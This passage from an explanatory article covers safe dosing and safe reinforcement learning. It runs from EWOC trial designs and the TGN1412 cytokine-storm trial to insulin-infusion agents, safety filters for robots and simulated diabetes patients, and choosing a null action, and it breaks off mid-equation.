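Most trials choose from a short list of doses, although EWOC can prescribe any amount. If a drug comes in steps of 25 mg and the doctors round down, the 46.5 mg in the example becomes 25 mg and the 54.6 mg becomes 50 mg, so a modest gain in certainty doubles the dose. In *Comparison between Discrete and Continuous Doses for EWOC Designs*, Diniz, Tighiouart and Rogatko simulated trials with continuous doses and with lists of 5, 6, 11 and 21 doses. With rounding down, the two shortest lists were the safest but gave poor estimates of the maximum tolerated dose. Continuous doses gave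 somewhat better estimates than any list. The share of patients who received roughly the right dose differed little, except with the list of five, which contained none of the true values.

### When the patients differ

EWOC as described so far assumes that everyone has the same maximum tolerated dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the cancer drug ABR-217620 in which this assumption probably failed. The target was a severe side effect in 20% of patients. Overall, 6 of the 39 patients (15%) had one, but the rate was 36% (4 of 11) in patients with kidney cancer and 7% (2 of 28) in patients with lung or pancreatic cancer, whose doses were too low.

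The doctors had adjusted each dose for the level of an antibody in the patient's blood, but not for the type of cancer. Eleven patients are too few to be sure that the type mattered, and the 95% interval for its effect includes zero. However, Tighiouart and Rogatko, working with Xu, found in simulations that ignoring a real difference led to more overdoses, while allowing for one that did not exist did little harm.

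Any rule that raises the dose as uncertainty falls has a weakness. Data on lung cancer patients reduce the model's uncertainty for every patient, so a kidney cancer patient may receive a higher dose even though the trial has hardly any data on such patients.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by binding to their CD28 receptor. Six men received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six in intensive care, describe what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Each of the six had received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Within 90 minutes all six had a severe inflammatory reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys.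 All six survived, but two needed organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The dose of TGN1412 had seemed very cautious, but its calculation did not allow for human cells responding more strongly to the drug than monkey cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks, according to the review *TGN1412*. Sims retraces the steps from there to the human dose in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Adjusted for body size, 50 mg/kg in a monkey is equivalent to 16 mg/kg in a person. The usual safety factor of at least 10 would have allowed up to 1.6 mg/kg, and the trial used a factor of 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg.

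The drug's effect depends on the share of receptors it occupies, which is roughly

C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. Sims puts K at 1.88 nanomoles per litre and the concentration after the trial dose at 18.7. The formula then gives the following values.

| Dose | Where it comes from | Concentration (nmol/L) | Receptors occupied |
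|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mg/kg | Human equivalent of the monkey dose | 2,992 | 99.9% |
| 1.6 mg/kg | Safety factor of 10 | 299 | 99% |
| 0.1 mg/kg | Dose in the trial | 18.7 | 91% |
| 0.01 mg/kg | A tenth of the trial dose | 1.87 | 50% |
| 0.001 mg/kg | A hundredth of the trial dose | 0.187 | 9% |

The 160-fold reduction lowered the calculated occupancy only from 99.9% to 91%, so a dose that was small in milligrams still had close to the maximum effect on the receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported a measured occupancy of about 45% to 80% under the same conditions, which is lower than calculated but still not small. Sims considers 90% a reasonable start for a drug that blocks a receptor, but less than 10% may be more appropriate for one that activates CD28, as TGN1412 does.

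The timing made matters worse. The infusions took 3 to 6 minutes each and started 10 minutes apart, but the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. On that schedule, five more men could start their infusions in those 50 minutes.

### How starting doses changed

Sims argues that a trial should start with the lowest dose likely to have any effect, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), instead of the highest dose researchers believe is safe. For TGN1412, this dose would be about 0.003 mg/kg if based on the concentration at which a related antibody made human T cells multiply in the laboratory, or about 0.001 mg/kg if based on 10% receptor occupancy. The volunteers received a hundred times the lower dose.

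After the trial, an expert group under Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations to the British government (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was that in trials like this, a single person should receive the first dose, and nobody else should be dosed until a reaction has had time to appear (listed among the interim proposals in Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007. According to RAPS (2016), it began reviewing the guideline after another first trial in humans, in France, left one person dead and five in hospital.

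The European Medicines Agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose at which researchers expect the drug to be active. Researchers then apply a further safety factor based on how new the substance is, how the effect varies with the dose and how relevant the animal tests are. They must state in advance the largest dose increase permitted between groups. Increases should be smaller where the effect rises steeply with the dose or where its course is uncertain.

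The guideline also suggests a slow infusion instead of a quick injection, so that doctors can stop partway. This helps only if symptoms appear while the infusion is running. The men given TGN1412 had received the full dose long before the first headache.

A dose can also be too low under these rules. For seriously ill patients, a dose far below the active range may be inappropriate. Very small doses can also be inaccurate, because some of the diluted drug may stick to the walls of its container. Sims points out that a low starting dose doesn't remove the danger, since later increases will eventually bring the dose into the active range. For that stage, Sims suggests, among other options, splitting a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third.

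### How acceptable doses add up

Repeated doses accumulate if the body has not cleared one before the next arrives. If a fraction r of each dose D remains when the next one is due, the amount in the body just after a dose approaches

D / (1 − r).

If half of each dose remains in the body when the next is given, the total approaches twice the single dose, and if 90% remains, it approaches ten times. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends that trials of repeated doses stay within the exposure already covered by single doses, unless the repeated doses prove easier to tolerate.

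Insulin stacking is a common and dangerous case. Insulin lowers blood glucose over several hours, so someone who measures their glucose soon after an injection sees only part of its effect. Suppose a person has a glucose level of 15 mmol/L and wants to reach 7. Each unit of insulin eventually lowers the level by 2, so the right dose is 4 units. An hour later, 30% of the effect has appeared and the level is 12.6. Going by this reading alone, the person injects another 2.8 units. The total of 6.8 units lowers the level by 13.6, to 1.4 mmol/L, which is life-threatening.

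The second dose was smaller than the first and would have been correct for someone with no insulin in their body. To avoid the error, the person has to subtract the insulin that has yet to act. In the example, that is 70% of the first dose, or 2.8 units, so the correct second dose is zero. An agent that decides from the latest reading alone will make the same mistake, however carefully it limits each dose.

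### Maintain, stop or change the rate

Intensive care patients often receive insulin as a continuous infusion, and staff adjust the rate after blood tests. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, collected 376,310 such decisions for 12,209 patients from the records of one US hospital, as training data for offline reinforcement learning. Hospital records do not explicitly label decisions to leave the rate alone, so Frost and Harris treat every glucose measurement as a decision and look at what happened to the rate from 5 minutes before it to at most 30 minutes after. They distinguish three actions, shown here for an infusion that runs at 6 units an hour.

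| Action | Definition | Insulin over the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | The rate changes by less than 0.25 units an hour | About 6 units |
| Stop | The rate falls below 0.1 units an hour | Almost none |
| Change | The rate changes by more than 0.25 units an hour without stopping | For example 4 units, after a reduction of 2 |

Someone who tells an agent to do as little as possible when in doubt could mean keeping the current rate, which is the smallest change, or stopping, which is the smallest dose. In this example the two differ by 6 units an hour. Stopping is better if the patient's glucose is falling fast, but it may be harmful if the glucose is already too high.

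Frost and Harris trained a model to imitate the staff. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored highest (0.94) at recognising when staff would stop the infusion and lowest (0.82) at recognising when they would do nothing. Frost and Harris suggest that clinicians may differ more over when to leave a patient alone than over when to act.

To keep models to safer adjustments, Frost and Harris removed all decisions that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units an hour. Their models can change the rate by one of 14 steps between −5 and +5 units an hour, maintain it, or stop the drug. These options match the recorded changes with an average error of 0.017 units an hour, because staff mostly use round numbers.

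The cap limits each change but not the total, so three increases of 5 units can take an infusion from 2 to 17 units an hour. The removed decisions might have provided evidence about when a larger change helps or harms, but an agent trained on the rest has none. The separate stop action lets an agent exceed the cap when reducing a dose. It can cut an infusion of 12 units an hour to zero in one step, although the largest ordinary reduction is 5 units.

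### How long until the next decision?

The dose a patient receives from an infusion depends on its rate and how long it runs. At 6 units an hour, a patient receives 1 unit if the next decision comes after 10 minutes and 12 units if it comes after two hours. An agent that misjudges when it will next act will therefore misjudge the dose.

Most research on reinforcement learning in medicine removes this information from the data. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies and found that 43 had converted irregular hospital records into regular time steps. A common method, called binning, averages all the readings within a window of, say, four hours. This can hide dangerous values, since blood glucose readings of 2.8 and 9.2 mmol/L average to a healthy 6.0.

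Binning can also make cause and effect appear reversed. Researchers usually pair the treatment in one window with the measurements from the window before, so that a treatment's effects don't appear among its causes. Suppose the windows run from 8 to 10 and from 10 to 12 o'clock, and a patient's glucose is normal before 10. A nurse sees a high reading at 10:05 and raises the insulin rate at 10:19. In the binned data, the increase follows the normal readings and comes before the high one, so the insulin appears to have raised the patient's glucose. In real intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where staff had responded to an abnormal reading.

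They then tested the consequences on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. Agents trained on the original, irregular data did best. All the agents trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that produced the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the irregular data.

Shorter steps did not solve the problem. Some agents trained on data that split a two-hour infusion into twelve 10-minute decisions. They learned to expect frequent chances to correct themselves, so in the irregular setting their actions could last much longer than intended. They also did worse than expected when they could act every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that the extra decisions gave the agents more chances to make errors that compound.

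The usual safety check, which estimates from past records how well a new policy would have done, did not reveal the damage from binning. With binned data, the estimated results were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the agents achieved. The simulation probably differs from a real ward in an important way, because its intervals were random, whereas staff tend to check a deteriorating patient sooner. But the overestimates are worrying because so few systems get any other test. Of the 50 studies, 45 relied entirely on past records, and only three tested their systems prospectively in people. One of the three concerned insulin for diabetes. Guangyu Wang and colleagues published a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning for type 2 diabetes in 2023, but trials at that stage are usually too small to measure how often rare overdoses occur.

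Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original intervals and discounting rewards by the actual time elapsed. Frost and Harris do this in Insulin4RL with a discount factor of 0.999 per minute, so a reward keeps 99% of its value after 10 minutes and 79% after four hours.

An agent can also choose the interval between checks. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, developed a method that selects both the treatment and the time of the next check, with a limit on the number of checks. It applies a stricter safety limit at each check so that the patient is likely to stay safe until the next one. Suppose glucose must not fall below 4 mmol/L and a given infusion rate could lower it by up to 1 mmol/L an hour. The agent may use that rate for one hour if the level is at least 5, and for two hours if it is at least 6.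 In their experiments, this method was safer and more effective than checking at equal intervals. It learns from recorded treatments how far a patient's state may drift between checks, so it could allow too long an interval for a patient who responds more strongly than those in the records.

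## Do the constraints of safe reinforcement learning hold in situations the agent was not trained on?

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. An agent that stays within the limit during training may exceed it in situations it wasn't trained on. In a 2026 test with simulated diabetes patients, seven of eight algorithms met their safety targets for the patients they had trained on but missed them for new patients. A safety filter, which checks each action before the agent takes it, restored much of the lost safety. But a filter relies on a model, which can also be wrong in a new situation.

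### A limit on average harm

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision or the force of a contact in newtons. It has to find the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ L,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and L is the limit. E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

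Lagrangian training turns the limit into a price. Suppose a delivery robot that drives at v metres per second earns an average reward of v per step and causes an average collision cost of v². With a limit of 0.25, its best speed is 0.5 m/s. The algorithm does not know this, so it puts a price λ on cost and repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy and measures the average reward and cost.
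2. It adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. In this example, the best speed for a given price is 1/(2λ).
3. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit.

With λ = 0.25, the robot drives at 2 m/s and the cost is 4. If λ rises by a tenth of the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, it becomes 0.625, and the robot slows to 0.8 m/s with a cost of 0.64. Eventually λ settles at 1 and the speed at 0.5 m/s, but the robot exceeds the limit until then.

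Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the limit at every update. It predicts how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, treating both as straight lines, and chooses the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. Because these predictions are accurate only for small changes, it also restricts the size of each change. Say the robot drives at 0.4 m/s and may change its speed by at most 0.1 m/s per update. The predicted cost at 0.5 m/s is 0.24, so the algorithm raises the speed to 0.5 m/s, where the true cost is 0.25. If the robot starts at 2 m/s instead, no permitted change brings the cost within the limit. The algorithm then ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as it can by slowing the robot to 1.9 m/s.

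Both methods limit an average, so they do not limit any single action. Suppose the average contact force may not exceed 10 N. A robot that makes 999 contacts at 9 N and one at 1,009 N meets this limit, even if the hard contact breaks a window. A limit of 50 N on the average of the worst 1% of contacts would rule this out, because the ten hardest contacts average 109 N. But such limits still allow failures in individual runs, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

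The average also covers only the situations that come up in training. If the delivery robot moves to a busier building where collisions are four times as frequent, its cost at 0.5 m/s rises to 1, four times the limit. Further training there would raise λ and slow the robot to 0.25 m/s. But designers normally fix the policy after training, so the robot keeps driving at 0.5 m/s.

### Filters that check every action

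A safety filter doesn't wait for an average. It compares each proposed action with a constraint and replaces any action that violates it. For continuous actions, the replacement is often the closest allowed action:

minimise |ũ − u|² over all allowed actions ũ,

where u is the proposed action. Engineers call this action projection.

Dalal and colleagues built an early learned safety layer in 2018. They first recorded the effects of random actions and trained a network to predict how much each action would change a safety measurement. The layer, added to the end of the policy, then corrected any action predicted to take the measurement past its limit. Suppose the contact force is 12 N, the limit is 15 N, and the network predicts that each unit of push adds 2 N. The layer reduces a proposed push of 4 to 1.5. If the object is twice as stiff as those in the data, that push raises the force to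 18 N, so the correction is too small.

Control engineers often write the constraint as a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h.

For a robot facing a wall, h can be the distance d. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes

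v ≤ α·d.

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away. If it always moves at the highest allowed speed, it covers 63% of the remaining distance each second, so it keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

This guarantee holds only if the robot moves as the model predicts. If the floor slopes and the robot drifts towards the wall at 0.3 m/s on top of its commanded speed, it hits the wall about two seconds after starting from 2 m. To prevent this, the designer subtracts the largest expected error e from the limit:

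v ≤ α·d − e.

| Distance to the wall | Speed limit | Speed limit with a margin of 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.1 m/s (the robot has to back away) |

The margin protects the robot only from drift of up to 0.3 m/s, and in a new place the designer may not know how strong the drift can be. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) note in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that designing a control barrier function requires complete prior knowledge of the system, although a learned approximation can partly replace that knowledge.

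The simple barrier also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. At 4 m from the wall it allows 4 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 m to stop from that speed. A predictive filter accounts for braking by simulating whether the robot could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still, if it took the proposed action and then switched to a backup such as full braking. If this robot is 2 m from the wall and makes a decision every half second, the filter allows at most about 1.56 m/s, the same limit that the stopping-distance rule gives for a half-second reaction time.

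### The nearest allowed action is not always the gentlest

A filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible can still choose a large action. If the robot is 2 m from the wall and proposes to move at 3 m/s towards it and 1 m/s sideways, the barrier filter reduces only the speed towards the wall, to 2 m/s. The robot still moves at 2.2 m/s overall, although the filter would also allow it to stand still.

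The filter can even make an action larger. Suppose the robot faces a cart instead of a wall, and the cart is 0.5 m away and approaching at 1.5 m/s. The gap may close at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1 m/s or faster. The null action, standing still, is therefore unsafe, and if the robot proposes it, the filter makes the robot retreat at 1 m/s.

Which action is nearest also depends on the units. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by slowing down by 0.4 m/s or by turning 20 degrees. If the angle is measured in degrees, slowing down is the smaller change. In radians, the turn is 0.35, so the filter would turn the car instead.

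### What an agent learns behind a filter

Projection makes different proposals look the same to a learning agent. At 2 m from the wall, proposals of 3, 5 and 10 m/s all become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer 3 to 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026) and compare its effects in two designs.

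In the first design, the filter is part of the environment. The agent learns the value of its proposals from experience, and this value is constant beyond the limit. In the second, the filter is part of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the executed action. Beyond the limit, the calculated change is zero, so the policy gets no signal to move its proposal back.

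Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a quadrotor. With policies that always choose the same action in the same state, the filter in the environment often did better, and several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. Penalizing the distance between the proposed and the executed action restores the missing signal. If the penalty is the squared distance and the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s, a proposal of 3 m/s gets a penalty of 1 and a proposal of 5 m/s gets a penalty of 9. With such penalties, the better of two versions of the policy design always matched or outperformed the environment design.

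A filter may also block so much that the agent never learns the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues proved that the most permissive filter, which intervenes only if an action would lead to a state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, doesn't have this problem. An agent that uses this filter during and after training never fails, and with enough training it can collect as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

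The experiments used a simulated car that had to stay inside a square wall and, in one of two tasks, avoid pillars. A predictive filter prevented all violations in every training run. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but two common methods without a filter had more. Both filtered agents ended up earning at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

The proof assumes that the environment's response to actions does not change, so it doesn't cover a new situation. For a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts instantly, the most permissive filter for the training conditions allows 2 m/s at 2 m from the wall, which leaves just enough room to stop. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 4 m to stop and hits the wall.

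An agent that has always trained with a filter may also depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some trained with a barrier filter, some with a reward for respecting the barrier, some with both and some with neither. The success rates below are from 1,000 random test layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
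|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, the agent that had trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter. The barrier reward, which includes a penalty for differing from the filter, greatly reduced the agent's dependence on the filter. An agent that depends on its filter could have a similar problem in a new situation if the filter's model is wrong there.

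The researchers then used the combined method to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when following its speed command would have caused a collision. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the moving foot and the front of the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not do. It also climbed outdoor stairs of different depths and roughness. These demonstrations suggest some ability to handle new stairs, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell.

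### The diabetes testbed

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) test unfamiliar situations more systematically in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simulator in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. The same dose can affect two patients very differently because they differ in how sensitive they are to insulin and how fast they absorb it. The agent can't observe these differences directly.

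For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm on a single patient and then tested it on new patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day, while tests lasted seven. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, with a target above 80%. They also calculated a risk index that gives extra weight to low glucose, with a target below 5.

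| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
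| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

CPO is constrained policy optimisation, and the two names ending in "Lag" are Lagrangian methods. The first seven algorithms met both targets for the training patients and missed both for the new ones. PCPO never came close to either target. Since the methods enforce their constraints in quite different ways, the problem is probably not a flaw in any single method. Training on one patient makes this a hard test, and agents that train on many patients might do better.

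Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive filter without retraining the agents. The filter takes the agent's highest-rated doses, pairs each with several possible meals and predicts the patient's glucose. Its model has learned a set of typical glucose curves and mixes them in the proportions that best fit the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient whose dose response the agent has never encountered.

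| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

The table gives the time in range with the filter and, in brackets, the change in percentage points. The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight are for type 2 patients with a pump. The gains for CPO and PPO-Lag were smaller in the other two groups. In patients without a pump, the filter also made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

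A simpler filter with fixed rules often made results worse. It corrected high glucose so strongly that the level fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again. Fixed rules did better than the predictive filter only for weak agents such as PCPO, because the predictive filter chooses among the agent's own proposals and can't help much if they are all poor.

### Where the diabetes filter stops working

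What the filter does depends on the patient's current glucose level.

| Current glucose | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Below 3.3 mmol/L (60 mg/dL) | Blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, for example 15 g |
| 3.3 to 4.4 mmol/L (60 to 80 mg/dL) | Nothing |
| 4.4 mmol/L or above | Penalises doses that it predicts will take glucose too low or too high |

Kwon and colleagues switch the filter off in the middle zone because small errors there caused it to recommend food repeatedly. But glucose below 3.9 is already too low by clinical standards. The patient therefore depends entirely on the agent in this zone, and that agent may have missed its safety targets for new patients.

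Above 4.4, the filter lowers a risky dose's score by a finite amount, so the agent may still choose it. Suppose the agent would otherwise choose a risky dose 60% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time. If the filter subtracts 3 from the logarithm of the risky dose's probability, the agent still chooses that dose about 7% of the time.

The threshold of 4.4 includes a margin of about 0.6 mmol/L for prediction error, as in the wall example. Kwon and colleagues proved that if the model has a given probability of overestimating glucose by no more than this margin, a dose that passes the check has at least that probability of keeping glucose above 3.9. In simulation, the model's average error over two hours was about 0.16, but the proof depends on the largest overestimate during the prediction period. An unreported meal or sudden stress could cause a much larger error. The filter does not measure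 its own uncertainty, so it would not become more cautious in such a case.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its controller estimates the risk of each dose and chooses only among doses below a risk threshold. If there are none, it gives the dose with the lowest estimated risk, which may not be the smallest dose. In simulation, this kept adults in range 82.0% of the time and adolescents 71.6%. But the controller trained for a month on each patient before a two-week test on the same patient, so the results do not show how well it would work on a new patient.

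### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

For robots that rely on cameras, several recent safety filters use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. A latent safety filter then estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from the predicted state. But a world model can predict harmless outcomes for situations missing from its training data. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that it never entered in the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

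UNISafe treats high uncertainty as a failure in itself. It trains several networks, each of which predicts the next latent state and how noisy it is. The uncertainty score is the spread of all the predictions combined, minus the average spread of the individual predictions. If the networks all predict the same wide range of outcomes, the score is zero, so noise alone doesn't raise it. If each predicts a narrow range but the ranges differ, the score is high.

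UNISafe detects uncertain states and learns how to avoid them. It gives a low safety value to any state from which the robot could no longer avoid an uncertain one, so it can intervene several steps ahead. Seo and colleagues tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
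|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and lack of data (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. A version that also avoided noise had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. More data would not reduce the noise, so it would not make that version any less cautious.

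The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. A robot switched on in an unfamiliar room may have no familiar state to return to. Avoiding uncertain states also prevents the robot from learning about them, which is also a problem for cautious controllers. Seo and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the uncertainty score to decide where to collect more data.

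### Confident but wrong

UNISafe fails if its networks agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car on an ordinary surface, then added a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned from the same data, in which the same state and action moved the car more slowly.

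Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the world model's recent prediction errors. At each step it compares the predicted latent with the one computed from the next image. It then sets a region around the next prediction, with a radius based on those errors, and evaluates the proposed action by the least safe state in that region. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

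In a test with a robot arm, the filter set the radius to a percentile of past errors. The percentile started at 80 because the target was for the error to exceed the radius in 20% of steps. It rose by 4 after each step in which the error exceeded the radius and fell by 1 after each step in which it did not. A fixed maximum kept the region from growing too large. The filter was most cautious at the start, when it had little data and used this maximum.

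In that simulated test, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal delayed the images or changed the time scale of the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled. Their own filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than two other filters. They also replayed failed throws on a real arm meant to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other filters.

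The filter can only react after the model has made an error, so the car has to enter the slippery zone before the filter can detect it. That is too late if the first slip causes the crash. Disagreement among networks can give a warning before the robot acts if the situation looks unfamiliar, while prediction error can reveal a change that the robot had no way to anticipate.

### Why a safe filter refuses safe actions

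Making any of these filters stricter also makes it block more harmless actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that part of this unnecessary blocking comes from the latent itself. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter can't distinguish them.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by sorting recorded steps into cells with similar latents and actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe step. If 30 of 200 safe steps share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15% of the safe steps to accept none of the unsafe ones. The filters they tested can distinguish steps within a cell, but not steps with exactly the same latent and action.

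Designers can instead accept a small chance of error. With at least 99 recorded unsafe actions, they can use conformal prediction to set a threshold so that a new unsafe action has at most a 1% chance of passing. As with novelty detectors, this guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar situations. The guarantee also limits the share of unsafe actions that pass, not the number of accidents. If an unfamiliar situation leads the agent to propose ten times as many unsafe actions, about ten times as many will pass, even if the 1% limit still holds.

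Mootz and colleagues describe related work by Lutkus and colleagues (2025), which shows that a barrier in the latent space can protect the real system if the barrier includes a margin proportional to the world model's error. The margin has to be based on the largest error anywhere the robot might go. The designer can't determine this from errors measured on familiar data, which is the same difficulty as with the drifting robot and the wall.

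A better latent reduces the number of safe actions that a filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task, each with the same limit on accepted unsafe actions. A separate network trained only to recognise danger had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Such a network can keep details that the world model discards, but it can't recover anything the camera didn't record. If an icy floor and a dry one look the same in the image, the filter has to apply the same speed limit to both, and a limit low enough for the ice is lower than the dry floor requires.

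## What does doing nothing mean for a machine that must keep acting?

A safety filter that finds no acceptable action still has to send the machine a command, and designers often choose one they regard as doing nothing. When the machine is already flying, driving or holding something up, several commands could count as doing nothing, and some are dangerous. Cutting power to a drone's motors makes it fall, and stopping a car at a junction can block an ambulance.

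### Five candidates for the null action

An uncertain agent can send a zero command, repeat its last command, hold its position, stop, or hand over to a fallback controller. The table gives the likely effects on four machines.

| Null action | Drone in flight | Car in a curve | Arm holding a load | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send zero | Falls | Coasts straight on and leaves its lane | Goes limp and drops the load | Delivers nothing |
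| Repeat the last command | Drifts or tips over | Keeps turning after the curve ends | Holds the load if it was at rest | Continues at the same rate |
| Hold the present position | Hovers, if it can measure its position | Impossible while it is moving | Holds the load, but pushes against anything in the way | Varies the rate to keep blood glucose level |
| Stop | Lands wherever it is | Brakes in its lane | Locks its joints, even on a trapped hand | Delivers nothing |
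| Hand over to a fallback controller | Flies back to its starting point | Pulls over where there is room | Lowers the load onto a table | Follows a schedule set by a doctor |

The effect of sending zero depends on what the numbers stand for. If a robot arm takes torques as commands, all zeros make it go limp, and if it takes velocities, they make it stand still. If it takes joint angles, they send every joint to its zero angle, which could be the largest movement available. Likewise, if an insulin agent outputs changes in the infusion rate, zero keeps the rate the same, but if it outputs the rate itself, zero stops the infusion.

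The choice of null action also determines which actions count as small. For a car at 100 km/h, braking to a halt is a large action if the null action is to keep driving, and no action if the null action is to stop. The same choice arises when setting the baseline for an impact measure.

### Why zero input can let a small error grow

In an unstable system, small errors grow unless something corrects them. A one-line example is

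x′ = 1.2·x + u,

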